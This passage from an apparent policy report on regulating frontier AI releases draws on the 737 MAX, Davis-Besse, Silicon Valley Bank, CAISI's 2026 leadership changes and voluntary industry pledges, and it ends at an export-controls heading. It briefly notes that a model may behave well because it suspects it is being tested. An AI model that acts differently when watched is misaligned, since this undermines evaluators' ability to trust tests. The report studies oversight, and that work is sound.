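John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argued in *Trust and Technology* (2010) that this is more than a way to save money. No test of a complex machine exactly reproduces its use, so somebody must judge whether the differences matter. The people who built the machine are best able to judge, but much of what they know comes from experience that they can't fully write down, so an outside regulator can't learn it all by reading more documents. In Downer's account, the FAA instead judges whether it can trust the people who do the technical work and the procedures they follow.

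For AI, this would mean asking who at the company can stop a launch, whether managers have overruled the safety team, and how quickly the company admits to an accident. An official can investigate this without knowing how to train a model. The answers also remain useful when the next model is released, whereas a test result may be out of date within months.

But aviation regulators have grounds for their trust. Downer argued in a later book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), that airliners owe their reliability largely to long experience with designs that change slowly. Investigators study each crash, manufacturers correct the fault, and the next aircraft closely resembles the last. Frontier models change far more between versions, and UK AISI's mistaken forecast about Zero Energy suggests that experience with one generation can leave even specialists poorly prepared for the next. A good record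 with older models is therefore weaker evidence about the next model than a good record with older aircraft is about the next aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail even when the regulator has strong legal powers. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

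Boeing had described MCAS to the FAA as a system for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents that described the change. The training officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

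The FAA had also delegated much of the safety analysis, including the part that covered MCAS, to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four. The House Transportation Committee's investigation (2020) found that some of the authorised employees knew of this result and did not report it to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

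An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials, although a jury acquitted the only one charged.

These findings don't show that delegation is always a mistake. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended it in January 2020 as an essential part of a system with a very good safety record. Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA a say over which employees could act on the agency's behalf. The main failure with MCAS was that the FAA relied on an analysis of an earlier design, and the people who knew the design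 had changed did not tell everyone who needed to know.

AI developers could easily repeat this failure. They often adjust a model after officials have tested it, and the findings may go to several agencies that do not share information with each other. Boeing needed a certificate and could be prosecuted for deceiving the agency about it. A frontier developer in the United States needs no certificate, so it has less reason to report a late change that might delay its launch.

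### Demanding reasons and evidence

One reply is that a regulator doesn't need to match the expertise of the firm's engineers. It can make the firm explain why the product is safe and then look for weak points in the explanation. Finding them is easier than writing the explanation, much as an editor can spot a gap in an argument she could not have written.

A developer can explain why a model is safe in what engineers call a safety case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term for a step-by-step argument that a system is safe to train or use in one specified setting, and has published templates and examples. The developer might claim that a model can't help with serious hacking because it fails a set of easier tasks. An official would then ask whether the tasks really are easier, whether the model had enough time and computing power, and whether it was trying to succeed. AISI has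 found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, so the developer's conclusion can depend on that limit.

An official could have read OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned and asked for the same comparison on difficult hacking exercises. That takes some technical knowledge, but far less than building Astra. The official would also need to know that the exercises mattered, which in this case was fairly clear after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

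Questions like these are enough when the claim is specific, someone outside the company can check the evidence, and the product stays on hold until the answer is satisfactory. They are not enough when the documents neither state nor hint at the crucial fact. An FAA engineer who believed that MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees had no obvious reason to ask what would happen at 2.5. Such questions also don't help much when even experts can't tell whether a test is valid, as when a model may be behaving well because it suspects it is being tested.

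The effect of a reviewer's question also depends on whether the product can be released without an answer. The American drug examiner who held up thalidomide asked for better data, and the law let her keep the drug off the market while she waited. Under the June 2026 order, an AI developer can receive a similar question on day 29, leave it unanswered and launch the model.

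## Why officials who see a risk may not act

An official who has correctly identified a risky release still has to decide whether to act, and can suffer for a mistake in either direction. Suppose that holding up a safe release costs the official K, in complaints, lawsuits and lost standing, and that letting a dangerous one through costs them B in blame. If they put the chance of danger at q, acting is in their own interest only when

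q × B > (1 − q) × K,

which means that q must be greater than K / (K + B). If K and B are equal, the official acts once danger seems more likely than not. If K is three times B, they wait until they are 75 per cent sure. The public would often want them to act much sooner, since a dangerous release can cost far more than a delay.

Officials may well have more to lose than to gain by acting on a risk, because the company will complain at once, while the harm may come years later or never. Regulatory capture, reliance on the company's goodwill, rivalry between agencies and political favour towards the company can all make them more reluctant. Political hostility towards the company can instead make them act too readily.

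### Four causes and the evidence for each

Capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees, and it can happen without bribery. Officials and company engineers often have the same training and meet every week, so they may come to agree about which risks are reasonable. An official who hopes to work for the company one day also has a private reason not to anger it. A lenient decision does not prove capture, since leniency is sometimes right. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, calls for evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry worked to move it. It would also suggest capture if officials who later joined a company had treated it more leniently than their colleagues did.

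Officials who depend on a company's goodwill for information may hold back even if they are hostile to it, because it could stop talking to them. They also see mainly what the company chooses to show them. Evidence of this dependence would include messages in which officials worry about losing access, or a decision based on company information that nobody had checked.

When agencies compete over who decides, one may keep its findings from another, or each may wait for the other to move. Sharing responsibility also lowers B, because each agency can blame another. Findings that never reach the decision-maker and duplicated work would suggest rivalry, though an ordinary division of labour can look similar to outsiders.

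Political favour makes it harder for an official to hold up a company's product, and political hostility makes it easier. To show either effect, one would need two models of similar risk that officials treated differently, in line with the developers' political relations.

### The shutdown order at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants and can order them to shut down. In 2001 it was worried about cracks in nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through a reactor vessel's lid. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could blow the nozzle out, and the reactor would lose cooling water. That August the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

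By mid-November 2001, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was the only one of 12 high-risk plants with neither a completed inspection nor an agreed date for one. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop on 30 March 2002. Inspections had found cracks at all six plants of similar design. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, and the agency's lawyers did not object.

The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reconstructed what happened next in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On 27 November a senior NRC manager told the company's president that the draft order had gone to the commissioners, and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. That afternoon the company sent a list of what it would do: shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and keep its backup safety systems ready.

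NRC staff voted on the offer the next day, and three preferred to issue the order. The manager in charge then called a second vote on whether an accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. This test was easier for the company to pass than the one in the draft order, which had required it to show that the nozzles were sound. The NRC accepted the offer, although its staff acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles.

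When the plant shut down in February, inspectors found cracks in 5 of its 69 nozzles. During the repairs, workers also found a hole in the lid, where leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of steel and left only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

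Bell concluded that the later date was due largely to "a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that staff seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the rules let them act whenever they lacked reasonable assurance of safety.

The commissioners unanimously rejected most of this. Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, replied in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the staff had agreed there was no significant safety concern, that the cracks were within the range they had predicted, and that nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion. A member of Bell's office also told ENR, an engineering magazine, that the report did not accuse staff of sacrificing public safety.

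Meserve was right that the hole was not the danger the staff had been debating. But the staff had drafted the order because nobody could be sure of the lid's condition without an inspection, and the hole showed how much they did not know. GAO also judged that the NRC's decision process lacked credibility, partly because the agency's own risk estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted, though the NRC (2004) denied that the estimate exceeded that level.

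The evidence of capture here is ambiguous. Staff considered the company's costs because one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on industry. That goal could be sensible policy or the result of industry pressure. Bell did not report that anyone was hoping for a job at FirstEnergy.

The evidence that the NRC relied on the company is much stronger. FirstEnergy had argued that its earlier inspections showed the plant was safe. In 2006 it admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC when making this argument, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The NRC's own inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid deposits but did not realise what they meant. GAO found that the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer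 questions.

The officials moved the shutdown forward by 42 days, from 30 March to 16 February, and the company agreed because it faced an order. That would count as official restraint by this report's definition. But the officials accepted a date 47 days later than they had first demanded, perhaps unnecessarily. FirstEnergy's president told Bell that the plant would have closed before 31 December if the NRC had called to say it was still unconvinced, and the NRC official in charge confirmed that the company had offered to close voluntarily.

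### The open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It depended heavily on deposits above the federal insurance limit, and it was badly prepared for rising interest rates. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve had plenty of access and could issue formal demands. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, they had made 54 findings against the bank since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed. That number of open findings was about three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023).

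The supervisors saw at least part of the problem that led the bank to fail. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 they noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They also planned to lower its rating for this risk, but the bank failed first. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes a "too deliberative" approach in which staff kept gathering evidence and looking for consensus. The bank's good rating from when it was smaller also made downgrades harder, because a new team of supervisors began by assuming it was well managed.

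Staff told the reviewers that their leaders had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect a formal agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In the model above, pressure from superiors had raised K.

This explanation calls for some caution. Michael Barr, who led the review, became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2022, so he was partly blaming policies adopted under his predecessor. One witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the supervisors had been assertive enough, but about processes and minor risks. The 31 open findings partly support this. About half concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, six concerned liquidity (the bank's ability to meet withdrawals), and only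 one concerned interest-rate risk. But three others criticised the board, internal audit and risk management, and those weaknesses did contribute to the failure.

Both explanations are probably true. Supervisors spent much of their effort on less important faults and were slow to press the important ones. A company's long list of open findings can therefore give a false impression of strict supervision.

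There is less evidence for the four causes. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, whose examiners supervised the bank. But directors of the regional Feds have no role in supervision, and the review gives other reasons for the delays. The lighter policy was political influence of a kind, but it helped mid-sized banks in general rather than favouring this one.

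### The curbs on CAISI

In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, the new head of the testing body CAISI, to resign days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the request came after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the reason was the administration's quarrel with the company.

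Political hostility seems at least as likely an explanation for Burns's removal as a precaution against regulatory capture. Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, but he could have stayed out of decisions about the company. Ties to the industry did not prevent David Sacks, a venture capitalist, from advising the White House on AI. The precaution would be a more convincing explanation if the administration had removed former OpenAI or Google employees from similar posts.

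Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. According to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, officials did not explain why Fall left. CAISI had three heads in about three months, just as the government was deciding what to do about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

In June, administration officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the executive order on early access. Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted security concerns to count for more in testing. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control, according to the Hindustan Times report. Others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the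 same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left CAISI out. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating repairs to software vulnerabilities, and again did not include CAISI among the agencies it named.

The White House denied any conflict. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that the president's AI agenda involved numerous agencies working closely together, and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Some secrecy about models' hacking skills may be sensible, but that would more easily justify removing sensitive details than stopping the reports altogether. The halt was supposed to last only while officials implemented the order. They finished the framework in August, yet in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having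 stopped publishing its research.

The evidence of rivalry is fairly good, although most of it comes from unnamed officials who may have been on one side of the dispute. There is much less evidence that rivalry led anyone to ignore a risky release. CAISI kept testing models and sharing its work inside the government, and Cairncross showed with Fable 5 that he was ready to intervene. The greater danger is that the officials with power act without the best technical advice, as they seem to have done in that case.

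Political hostility may also have made the government harsher towards Anthropic. But it cannot fully explain the June interventions, because officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 when their relations with that company were much better.

OpenAI defended CAISI, calling for the centre to have more money and responsibilities and discussing with administration officials the importance of preserving its power. This could be a sign of capture, since companies seldom ask for a stronger examiner, or OpenAI may have preferred experienced testers to security officials it did not know. Comparing CAISI's and UK AISI's findings on the same models would help show whether CAISI was too gentle, but too few of CAISI's findings are public.

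### The advantage of having read the rules

The unpublished framework for early government access raises a related worry about favouritism. In September, a coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. The coalition argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers and leaves everyone else uninformed, Stan reported.

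A company that knows the threshold would have an advantage because it can estimate early on whether its next model will cross it, and plan its launch around a month of testing. Others may wait for a review they don't need, or announce a launch date and then have to change it. Customers and investors may also prefer the company with the more predictable schedule. Officials need not intend this advantage, and the large developers are not known to have asked for the threshold to be kept secret.

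The objection does not yet matter much for most small companies, because few can build a model with the cyber capabilities that the framework covers. It matters more for developers of open-weight models that are catching up with the leaders. They have the most to gain from knowing where the threshold is, and their models are the ones officials would benefit most from hearing about before release. Officials left these developers out, which made them less likely to volunteer a model for testing.

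The White House has promised to share the criteria with developers who need them. If officials did so promptly for any developer that asked, that would answer much of the charge of favouritism. The charge would be much stronger if smaller companies asked and had to wait months, or if their reviews regularly took longer than those of large companies with similar models.

### The case for staying close

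A regulator could avoid some of these problems by working less closely with companies, but it would learn less, because companies are more willing to report a fault to an official who will help them fix it. A cooperative regulator can also settle matters quickly. At Davis-Besse, the two sides reached an agreement about two days after the telephone call. One NRC official described the litigation that a shutdown order might bring as very burdensome. UK AISI's work with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 had a similar advantage.

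In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that repeated dealings, mutual trust and room to bargain help officials and companies cooperate, but also make it easier for companies to capture officials. Their remedy was to let a public interest group see everything the regulator sees and take part in the negotiations. This would be difficult for AI models when much of the information is classified or commercially valuable, but weaker forms of outside scrutiny can still help.

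The simplest remedy is to require officials to publish their findings and reasons. The NRC took a year to write down its reasons for the Davis-Besse agreement. If it had been required to publish them in November 2001, staff would have had to explain why they were accepting a plan that did not clearly meet four of their five principles. Some findings need to stay secret for a while. News of a bank's weaknesses can start a run, and a description of a jailbreak can help attackers until the developer blocks it. Officials could publish such findings after the problem is fixed, and until then say that they have asked for a fix.

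Moving officials between the companies they oversee reduces the influence of friendships and inherited assumptions. Silicon Valley Bank got a new supervisory team in 2021, and 24 of the 31 open findings date from after the team was due to take over that July. The comparison somewhat favors the new team, because the bank had had more time to resolve older findings and the new team applied stricter standards. The new team also needed considerable time to make its first assessments. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so an AI tester who needs a year to learn how a company works would miss several releases.

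A second agency can catch what the first overlooks, but California's banking regulator also oversaw Silicon Valley Bank and the bank still failed. A second agency helps most when it can run its own tests and warn the public or ministers directly. UK AISI can do this for American models if it gets them in time. Inside the US government, CAISI could be a similar check on the security agencies if it were free to publish.

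Outside watchdogs usually investigate only after a decision has been made. Bell investigated Davis-Besse because the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had complained about the NRC's oversight, and his investigators learned of the two votes by interviewing the staff. The Commerce Department also has an inspector general, who could examine the export order against Fable 5 in the same way. Such an inquiry cannot change the release that prompted it, but an official who expects an inquiry has more to lose by ignoring a warning or by acting on a poor one.

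## Why a developer might follow a request that is not law

When officials ask a developer to hold back a release and no law requires it to wait, the developer can refuse. Companies often comply anyway. Their reasons matter because some pressures restrain dangerous releases more than safe ones, while others restrain both equally.

### What a developer loses by refusing

The most obvious reason is fear that the official making the request could later issue an order or help write a law. The order can rest on a power unrelated to AI, as when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

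Government contracts also give officials leverage, but only over a company that has or wants them. By June 2026, the administration's dispute with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts had left officials with less business they could threaten to withdraw, which may be one reason their informal requests failed.

Reputation can matter even when no money is at stake. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite drew on interviews with executives whose companies had been through public scandals. Few companies had suffered serious financial damage from the publicity, yet the executives cared deeply about their own good name and the company's. This pressure is weaker than it could be for AI developers because officials usually make their requests in private, and refusing a request that nobody hears about does little harm to a company's reputation.

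Investors and insurers can give a developer a financial reason to heed an official's concerns. If a developer launches after a written warning and someone is harmed, the warning will look bad in court, and an insurer that knows of it may charge more or refuse cover. This is mostly theoretical so far, since there is no public case of an insurer holding back a frontier model. Investors can favor either delay or release. Anthropic's shares rose the day it announced its November delays, but shareholders who want revenue may press for an early launch.

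Officials can help developers as well as threaten them. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes programmes in which governments gave technical assistance and good publicity to firms that met environmental goals. Governments give AI developers skilled testers who attack their safeguards, and perhaps intelligence about who is misusing their models. A developer may fear that it would lose this help if it refused a request.

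Finally, a developer may follow a request because some of its staff agree with the officials. Braithwaite watched safety directors at coal mines take the inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and suggest that it would pay if the inspector insisted. A safety team that has lost an argument about a launch could similarly use an official's request to strengthen its case within the company.

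Braithwaite also found nursing homes that made expensive changes in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Some managers said they agreed that the changes were best for the residents, and others said they made them "because it is the law". An official who can only make an informal request can appeal to the first reason but not the second. When binding rules are weak, officials therefore lose some influence even over people who would obey a law without being threatened.

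### Persuasion with sanctions in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite built a theory of regulation on this mixture of motives. Firms that care mainly about money will exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion alone, but a regulator that relies mostly on punishment will insult firms that were trying to behave well, and they will learn to resist. The regulator should therefore begin with persuasion, punish a firm that takes advantage, and cooperate again once the firm puts things right. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat.

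*Responsive Regulation* argues that punishments should rise in steps. In its example, a regulator first tries persuasion, then sends a warning letter, seeks civil fines, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. The book calls this an enforcement pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base, where the firm complies to avoid the harsher penalties above.

The threat of shutting a firm down is much weaker when a regulator has no milder penalties to use first. Closure is too harsh for most offences, so the regulator will rarely dare to order it, and the firm knows this.

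The theory has some empirical background but has been tested less than its popularity might suggest. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes a classification of 96 Australian regulators, in which one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. A consumer group's lawyer called the broadcasting tribunal's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show whether such agencies achieved more than others, and he did not settle how much a regulator can achieve by bluffing.

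In June 2026, American officials lacked most of the middle of the enforcement pyramid, the measures between persuasion and severe sanctions. On 12 June they went from telephone calls to an export order within a day. Using the order made the threat of another more believable, but it also gave officials a reason to hesitate next time, because it showed how many harmless users such an order cuts off. A public warning, or an order limited to one dangerous feature, would suit a moderate risk better. For frontier models, British officials have only persuasion, the base of the pyramid.

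Tit for tat also requires both sides to agree on what counts as cheating. In June the two sides disagreed even about whether Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. A company that believes it was punished while cooperating has less reason to cooperate again.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails when a purely profit-seeking firm deals with the regulator only once. Frontier developers are better placed to learn to cooperate because they release models every few months and expect to deal with the same government again. But after CAISI's changes of leadership in 2026, a company may doubt that a new official will remember or honour what it did for the last one.

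### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control, where governments often negotiate voluntary agreements with firms instead of legislating. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) and their earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), model a firm and a regulator bargaining over how much the firm will cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a cut, and both sides know how likely that is. Because an agreement is cheaper to carry out than a law, a single firm and its regulator in the model can always find a deal that leaves both better off. The size of the cut they agree on depends on the chance of legislation.

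A developer may accept a voluntary agreement to avoid a law that would cost it more. In an invented example, a law would cost an AI developer $100 million, with $80 million going to useful safeguards and $20 million to procedures that a voluntary agreement would avoid. If the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing, refusing a deal costs the developer $40 million on average, so it will pay for up to half of the safeguards. The government has a 40 per cent chance of getting all of them by law, so it will accept no less than 40 per cent of them, assuming it cares only about the amount of safeguards and values each dollar's worth equally. The two sides will therefore agree on 40 to 50 per cent of the safeguards. If the chance of a law rises to 80 per cent, they will agree on 80 to 100 per cent.

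An agreement made under a weak threat of legislation may therefore require little, even if every signatory keeps it. Lyon also suggests, more pessimistically, that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. In that case, a signed agreement is not evidence that the companies feared a law.

American power plants provide good evidence that a credible threat changes behaviour before anyone carries it out. The Clean Air Act required owners who substantially modified an old plant to meet the strict limits for new ones, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hardly enforced this for decades. In 1998 it signalled that it would start, and between November 1999 and the end of 2000 it took action over 46 plants. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, estimated how likely the EPA was to sue each plant's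 owner from the plant's past emissions and investments. They then compared monthly emissions, allowing for lasting differences between plants and for changes that affected them all. At plants where the chance of a lawsuit was one standard deviation higher, emissions had fallen by about 10 per cent just before the lawsuits began.

The owners had good reason to do this, because Keohane and colleagues also found that the EPA was less likely to sue plants with lower current emissions. But the EPA was enforcing an existing statute, and owners faced fines of up to $25,000 a day and might have had to buy equipment costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The owners also knew what the agency disliked and could measure it, whereas AI developers are much less sure which precautions will keep officials away.

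### A model of a single request

Suppose that officials ask a developer to delay a release. The developer complies if

C < pL + R,

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that a refusal brings an order, L is the loss that the order would cause, and R covers all the other costs of refusing, such as lost contracts or a damaged reputation. All the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

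If complying costs $60 million, an order costs $200 million, and R is zero, the developer complies when p is greater than 60/200, or 0.3.

The chance that officials follow a refused request with an order may differ between risky and safe releases. It will be higher for risky releases if officials judge models well, and similar for both if they judge badly. The table assumes that officials ask for a delay in every case and that the developer knows both chances.

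| Chance of an order if the release is risky | Chance of an order if it is safe | Releases the developer delays | Developer's saving if it makes a risky release safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | Risky only | $20 million |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Both | Nothing |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | Neither | $10 million |

In the first row, the threat works as intended. Officials in the second row can barely tell the two kinds of release apart but are fairly ready to act, so they delay both. Officials in the third row are equally unsure but seldom act, so developers ignore them. When officials judge releases poorly, their threat is therefore either indiscriminate or ineffective, depending on how willing they are to carry it out.

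The last column shows how much the developer saves by making a model safe in advance. A developer facing a request chooses the cheaper of complying, which costs $60 million, and refusing, which costs p × $200 million on average. In the first row, it would pay $60 million to comply for a risky model but expect to lose only $40 million by refusing for a safe one, so making the model safe saves it $20 million. The indiscriminate threat in the second row delays the most releases, but the developer pays $60 million either way and so has no reason to make any of them safer. Even the mostly empty threat gives it some reason to, because refusing has a slightly lower expected cost for a safe model than for a risky one.

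A stronger threat is not always better, either. Suppose that refusing a request also costs the developer $25 million in lost government business, whether or not the model is safe. The developer now complies when p is greater than 0.175. The officials in the first row, who had stopped only risky releases, now stop safe ones too, while those in the third row, who had stopped nothing, now stop only the risky ones. Contracts and official displeasure can thus make up for officials' timidity, but they also let confident officials delay models they think are probably safe.

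### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is competition between developers. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, waiting may cost $120 million instead of $60 million, and the developer will then comply only if p is above 0.6. Officials could lower the cost again by asking the rival to wait too, if they can reach it. Segerson and Miceli found that an agreement among several firms is harder to achieve because each firm would like the others to do the work needed to prevent a law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms still have reason to join even though others benefit without joining. An agreement that only the more careful developers keep could therefore survive, but it would leave out the companies whose releases officials may most want to slow.

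The model also leaves out how a developer's response to one request affects what officials do later. If a developer refuses in June, officials may be quicker to issue an order in September, so refusing is worse for the developer than the formula shows. But a developer that gives in easily may invite more requests.

Real developers also have to guess p. If officials are 70 per cent likely to issue an order but the company thinks the chance is 20 per cent, it will refuse a request it would have followed had it known the real odds, and it will probably receive an order. Something like this may have happened to Anthropic on 12 June, although the company might also have expected an order and refused to withdraw its models anyway because it thought the request was wrong. A clear warning prevents refusals based on a wrong guess, but not those based on disagreement with the request.

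The formula also leaves out whether an order would be lawful. A company may give way even to a doubtful order because fighting it in court is slow and expensive. A 1997 opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the American television ratings of the 1990s as "extorted regulation". President Clinton had let broadcasters know that the government would act if they did not control themselves, and they agreed to a "voluntary" system at a White House summit. The article argued that they might have won in court on free speech grounds, but that the fight would have been expensive and bad for their public relations. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave Clinton's threat some legal backing, since it let the communications regulator draw up ratings guidelines if the industry failed to produce acceptable ones. Still, the case shows that informal pressure can obtain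 things that a government might have no right to demand, which is a drawback as well as a strength.

### How companies kept the 2023 pledges

Fifteen AI companies made the Biden White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The eight commitments included testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The White House attached no penalty and set up no way to check what the companies did, so p in the model was close to zero and only R remained, mostly in the form of reputation.

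In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

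Companies did best where the commitment cost them little. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but many companies earned those points without effort because they made no such models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average there was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.)

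Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements. The other 14 companies had also promised to share information, and most had more than a year to make a similar agreement.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and their conduct may have been better. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring also involved a fair amount of judgement, since the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the points. Wang and colleagues report that MIT Technology Review found a similar pattern when it questioned the first seven signatories earlier. Companies had made progress on testing and watermarking but showed less evidence of sharing information or reporting publicly.

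The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Reputation may work best on prominent companies that deal with the government often, which could explain the gap. But these companies also had the most staff to write safety documents, and some of the commitments made little sense for firms that mainly use other companies' models. Wang and colleagues could not tell how far the pledges had changed any company's behaviour. The scores therefore show that companies neglected some promises, but they can't show that the White House caused them to keep the rest.

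### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence repeats the 2023 method with fewer companies and a narrower subject. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of checks: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

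The accord imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and names no auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also does not prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that one stated purpose of the accord is to give customers and the public more confidence in AI systems. This suggests that the signatories hope it will improve their reputations.

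The text contains a faint threat of legislation, a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a president who doesn't want a law can expect to get only a modest agreement. The threat from Congress may be more serious after the November elections, but the companies signed before then.

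On 3 December the administration and the companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each company to have its internal team, its auditor and a process for putting the controls in place, and a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. The loosest promise concerns the board committees, whose members are best placed to overrule a chief executive who wants to launch. The companies only "will aim to" have these committees meet by the January date to review compliance, CNA reported.

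Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public checking. The accord suits its signatories fairly well because nearly all of them are frontier developers. The December dates add some precision, although a company could meet them with a weak auditor and low standards. The accord still lacks public checking because the auditors report to the company's own board.

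The White House's Super Intelligence Force could make up for part of this. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump announced the force on 4 October, so the report should appear around the start of February, just after the last of the companies' deadlines. Refusing would have visible consequences if officials said beforehand that the report would name any company that missed a deadline, or would recommend a law if several did. They are not known to have said either.

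A company can meet every deadline without delaying a release or telling officials about one, because none of the four layers requires either. An auditor may still find a fault that the company decides to repair before launch, but officials deserve credit for that repair only if the company would not have hired an auditor anyway. Anthropic had promised to bring in outside evaluators before it signed the accord, and they were already working inside the company when the December dates were set. The accord is more likely to have made a difference at a signatory that had no such plans.

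## Existing legal powers that can reach a release

How much a developer risks by refusing an official request depends on what officials can lawfully do next. British and American officials have no power designed for stopping a dangerous AI model, so they must rely on trade, procurement, consumer or privacy law. The European Union has a power designed for AI models, but its officials have been able to use it only since August 2026.

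### Export controls

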